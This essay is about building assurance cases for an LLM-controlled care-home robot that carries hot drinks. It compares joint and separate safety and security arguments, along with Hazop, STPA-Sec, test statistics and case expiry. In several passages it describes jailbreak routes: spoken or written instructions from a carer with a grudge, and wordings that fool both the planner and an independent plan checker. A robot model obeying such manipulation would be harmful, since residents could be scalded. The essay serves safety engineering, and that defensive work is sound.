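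The safety team lists its assumptions about security, such as that nobody can change the gripper rule's settings. The security team turns each assumption into a claim and supports it with its own evidence. The teams then compare the two cases at agreed points, and again whenever either case changes. Wagner and Carlan propose explicit interfaces between the safety case of a self-driving system and that of the vehicle around it, in which each case lists its assumptions and guarantees. The same arrangement could connect a safety case to a security case.

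A framework from Zenzic, a British organisation for self-driving vehicles, also gives security threats their own line of argument, alongside functional and operational safety. However, it is guidance for running vehicle tests and does not evaluate whether this separation works. Wagner and Carlan's template did not yet cover security in 2024.

This approach takes little extra work because it matches how companies and standards are already organised. Specialists write and check each case, and details that might help an attacker can stay in the security case. The main drawback is that there may be a gap between the safety and security cases. The safety team might assume that "security prevents unauthorised orders", and the security team might prove that. But the carer with a grudge is authorised, so a resident could be scalded even if every statement in both cases is true.

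### One joint case

Bloomfield and several colleagues have argued for more than a decade that safety and security belong in one argument. Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues call a safety demonstration "incomplete and unconvincing" unless it considers security, and they have used claims, arguments and evidence to work out how security considerations change an existing safety case.

*Impact of security on safety*, by Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher, describes a hazard analysis based on Hazop, an established method in which a team takes each flow of data or material in a system and asks what would happen if it were missing, late or wrong. In the security-informed version, security specialists join the team, which considers malicious acts as well as failures as possible causes. The team then judges how likely someone is to exploit each weakness and how well the proposed measures would work.

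On the care-home robot, one flow runs from the planner to the motion controller. The team might ask what would happen if the command to open the gripper were wrong. All the causes, from a misheard word to a carer's lie, would then go in one row of the worksheet. The team would also have to add the flow of speech from a person to the microphone, which it could easily miss if it drew only the robot's own components.

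Bloomfield and colleagues tried the method on a research vehicle. They assumed a skilled attacker with expert knowledge, because anyone can buy a vehicle and practise on it. For one camera connection, they listed both an ordinary hardware fault and an attack, and recommended checks that the picture was live and of good quality. They also found that altered data sent to the planner could make the vehicle drive into obstacles its laser sensor had detected, or brake hard in the middle of a junction. Technical notes from the same project, *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), develop an argument for such a vehicle, from claims to evidence.

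In an earlier trial on aircraft electronics, Netkachova, Müller and colleagues built a layered joint case for a gateway that controls data passing between two security domains (*Investigation into a Layered Approach to Architecting Security-Informed Safety Cases*).

These trials show that engineers can build such a case. They are weaker evidence that a joint team finds dangers that two separate teams would miss. The research vehicle was also less mature than a commercial product. The method takes a lot of expert time because both kinds of specialist must review every row. Bloomfield and colleagues expect PAS 11281, the British code of practice behind their method, to be challenging for industry. *Security Informed Safety* (2025), from the British Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), offers a framework for the joint argument because there was little guidance on how to structure one.

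### Starting from unsafe control

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts with how someone or something could lose control of a system safely or otherwise, and only later asks why. William Young and Leveson extended it to deliberate causes as STPA-Sec. For the care-home robot, the analysis has four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Here the loss is a scalded resident, and the hazard is hot liquid that can reach someone's skin.
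2. Draw the control structure, which shows who gives commands to what, and what information comes back. People instruct the planner, the planner commands the motion controller, and the motion controller moves the arm.
3. Ask when each command would be unsafe. It may be unsafe to give it, to fail to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too early or too late.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about. STPA-Sec includes an opponent among the possible causes.

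The third step is the most useful for this robot:

| | Open the gripper | Keep the cup level |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe if given | The cup is above a sleeping resident | A resident is already drinking from the cup and tries to tip it |
| Unsafe if not given | A resident has taken hold of the cup and is pulling | The planner orders the wrist to turn over someone's lap |
| Wrong time | The cup has not reached the table | The correction comes after the tea has started to spill |
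| Wrong duration | The gripper opens halfway and catches the handle | The correction ends before the robot has crossed a door threshold |

This reveals two problems with the gripper rule. A robot that may open its gripper only over a surface can still pour tea over someone by turning its wrist with the gripper shut. The rule also creates a small danger, because the robot will hold on to the cup while a resident tugs at it. The analyst can find both problems without knowing anything about jailbreaks or the speaker's motive.

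Friedberg and colleagues demonstrated a variant called STPA-SafeSec in 2017 on part of a power grid, which is quite different from a robot that takes instructions in natural language. The method is laborious and does not estimate how likely any scenario is or how difficult an attack would be, so the manufacturer would still need a method for rating both.

STPA-Sec is also an analysis rather than an argument, so it works best as a source of claims for an assurance case. A sensible approach for the care-home robot would be to use STPA-Sec to find the unsafe commands, cover spoken orders and written notes in one joint case, and keep a separate security case for break-ins to the software and servers.

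### A worked argument for the care-home robot

The top claim is that no one can use words to make the robot scald a resident. This has to include written notes and recordings, because the planner takes in words through its cameras as well as its microphone. The case also has to specify the software version, cups, drinks and kind of home it covers.

"No one can" needs a limit as well, since any control system can fail. The manufacturer could take it from the rating of the gripper rule, PL e. Four smaller claims support the top one:

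| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits prevent a scald under any plan | Analysis of unsafe commands; reliability calculations; tests with hostile commands sent straight to the motion controller; inspection of the planner's access | Any series of commands that puts hot liquid on a test dummy, or any way for the planner to change a limit |
| A plan checker independent of the planner catches dangerous plans | Design records of what the checker receives; attacks by testers who know how it works | A wording that repeatedly gets past both |
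| Only identified people can order hot drinks | Tests with strangers, recordings and imitated voices; visits to see how homes use their badges | A hot drink served on a stranger's order, or a staff badge left on the tray |
| The manufacturer finds and deals with new attacks in time | Indicators with thresholds; named staff; a rehearsal with a jailbreak planted in one robot | A scald with no earlier warning, or a fix after which the same attack still works |

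The assurance case has to rely mostly on the first sub-claim. Testers can check it by replacing the planner with a program that sends the worst commands it can find, so they don't need to jailbreak anything. This covers every story a visitor might tell, including those nobody has thought of yet.

The gripper rule is not enough for this sub-claim. The manufacturer would also have to add a limit that keeps a hot cup level near people, and make sure that "a surface" means a table, not somebody's lap. Even then, the arm could sweep a cup already on the table into a resident's lap without gripping it. Force limits make this less likely but don't rule it out, because a full cup is easy to knock over.

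Serving cooler tea is the only one of these measures that deals with every route. If the robot carried nothing hot enough to injure anyone, the manufacturer would need far less evidence about grippers and wrists. But the tea would be lukewarm, and residents who wanted it hotter would have to get it from a carer. A manufacturer that kept the tea hot would have to show that another measure covers the sweeping arm, or narrow the top claim to drinks that the robot is holding.

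For the plan checker, the difficult word is "independent". The chance that a harmful plan gets through is:

P(harmful plan gets through) = P(planner accepts) × P(checker misses it, given that the planner accepted)

If the planner accepts half of an attacker's attempts and the checker misses 5% of harmful plans, the attacker's success rate is 2.5% only when the 5% holds for the plans that fooled the planner. If the same wording also hides the danger from the checker, its miss rate on those plans may be close to 100%, and about half of the attempts will succeed. RoboGuard's trouble with the word "boiling" shows that this is a realistic worry.

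The restriction by speaker would stop many visitors but not the carer with a grudge, and the case should include this limitation. If the manufacturer left out the physical limits, this carer would only have to fool two AI models.

Monitoring keeps the other claims under review after sale. Ratiu and colleagues suggest indicators for the monitoring itself. Three of them suit the robot well. The first triggers if an injury happens without warning from any lower-level indicator. The second triggers if the same violation comes in again before staff have finished analysing the last one, which suggests they can't keep up. The third triggers if a response fails to stop the violation from recurring.

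An attacker may practise on another robot of the same model, so the manufacturer might see no failed attempts before the one that works.

### What test results can show

A test result supports a claim only if it would be less likely were the claim false. In terms of odds:

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(result if the claim is true) ÷ P(result if the claim is false)

Suppose the robot correctly carries out 9,990 of 10,000 harmless orders. A robot that anyone could jailbreak would probably do just as well, because none of the orders was a jailbreak attempt. The result is nearly as probable for a robot that can be jailbroken as for one that can't, so the ratio is about 1 and the odds barely change.

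The result on harmless orders does little to support any of the sub-claims. Such orders seldom push the robot against its limits, give the checker nothing dangerous to catch, and come from people who are allowed to order drinks. They also don't show how the monitoring staff would handle an attack. The result belongs under a separate claim that the robot is useful and that staff have no reason to switch the checker off.

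Testing against a fixed set of known attacks gives slightly better evidence. If none of 300 attacks succeeds, solving (1 − p)^300 = 0.05 gives an upper limit of about 1% for the success rate p, at 95% confidence. But the calculation assumes that future attacks will resemble a random sample from the same collection, and an attacker will look for one outside it.

Developers can also train a model on the attacks later used to test it, or on similar ones. A defence may then do well against familiar attacks but badly against others, as RoboGuard did in the independent benchmark.

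Passing a fixed set may add little confidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the manufacturer initially sees a 10% chance that its planner withstands every practical jailbreak. Such a planner would pass the fixed set 99% of the time, and one with an undiscovered weakness would pass 80% of the time. A pass would then raise the manufacturer's estimate from 10% to about 12%.

Now suppose that skilled testers spend a month inventing attacks for this particular robot, and would miss a real weakness only 20% of the time. If they find nothing, the belief rises to about 35%. This test is much more informative, but its result is still a poor basis for relying on the planner's refusals to protect people.

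Fixed sets of jailbreaks are still worth running after every update. A pass is only weak evidence for the claim, but an old jailbreak that works again refutes it.

Testing alone would not show that the physical limits are reliable enough either. To show with 95% confidence that a limit meets PL e, which requires less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours, the manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, or more than 3,400 years with one robot. Engineers instead calculate the failure rate from component data and the circuit design.

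### When the case should expire

A newly published jailbreak may immediately make a claim about what people can get the planner to do false, whereas a claim about a gripper can stay true for years if nobody changes the gripper. The assurance case therefore needs an expiry date and a list of events that would end its validity early.

Wagner and Carlan recommend "live" safety cases, which engineers update after every change that affects safety, and which detect automatically which claims a change touches. Bloomfield and colleagues would also review the hazard analysis periodically, and when new information about threats or vulnerabilities comes out. For the care-home robot, the following events should trigger a re-assessment:

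- The manufacturer replaces the language model or edits its standing instructions.
- Someone publishes a jailbreak that works on the planner's model or a close relative.
- The robot gains a new skill, such as pouring from a kettle.
- A home changes its cups, its tables or the people who may give orders.
- An indicator goes over its threshold, or the manufacturer has to report a vulnerability under EU law.

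The manufacturer may be able to reuse some of its old evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) develops a conservative statistical framework for doing this with autonomous vehicles. For the robot, a thousand months without incident under the old language model would be weak evidence about the new one, but most of the evidence for a cup-levelling limit that runs on an unchanged controller should still apply.

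No formula gives the right expiry date. Six months might be a reasonable start for the claims about the planner and the checker, with a shorter period if testers keep breaking them sooner. The manufacturer has to decide in advance what happens on that date. If nobody has renewed the case, the robots could be limited to carrying cold drinks until somebody does. This would inconvenience the homes and give the manufacturer a strong reason to renew on time.

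### Can a manufacturer argue its way to any conclusion?

An assurance case can become a justification for a decision managers have already made. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed key dangers, and that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. A robot company with a launch date could easily make the same mistake.

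The independent assessment that UL 4600 requires is a weaker safeguard than it may appear. The assessor can be an employee of the same company, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written by one of the standard's principal contributors. The assessor mainly audits whether the assurance case is complete and traceable, while experts from the development team do the detailed technical assessment. A case could therefore pass the audit even if its argument about laps and tables is wrong.

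The best reply is to write down what would refute each claim before testing starts, and to give the testers a reason to look for it. The manufacturer could pay them for each successful attack instead of for a finished report. Someone who does not answer to the sales department should decide whether a refuted claim stops the launch. People could still be dishonest, but a manager who wanted to ignore a test result, such as a scalded dummy, would have to put that decision in writing.

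A related worry is that few assessors know both safety and security. A safety assessor may be able to check a PL e calculation but not to judge whether a month of jailbreak testing was adequate, and a security assessor may have the opposite problem. The manufacturer could hire two assessors, who would have to agree on the claims that involve both fields, but this costs more, which matters to a small robot company. A well-designed limit reduces the expense because it lets a conventional safety assessor check the most important claim without judging the planner's language.

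Publishing a case might also help attackers, who could read which wordings the testers tried and which nearly worked. UL 4600 does not require publication, and a UL 4600 assessment report covers conformity without disclosing the case's contents. But if the whole case were secret, care homes and residents would have little to rely on beyond the manufacturer's claims.

Companies have already published parts of their safety arguments for self-driving vehicles. Wagner and Carlan published the top nine levels of theirs but withheld the detailed templates, and Aurora published the top four levels of its own. The robot manufacturer could publish its claims, limits, expiry date and test results, and withhold the wording of successful jailbreaks until it has fixed the problem. It would lose little by publishing the cup rules, because a visitor who has read them still cannot get around them by talking.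 The argument should not rely heavily on any measure that the manufacturer thinks it must hide to keep it working.
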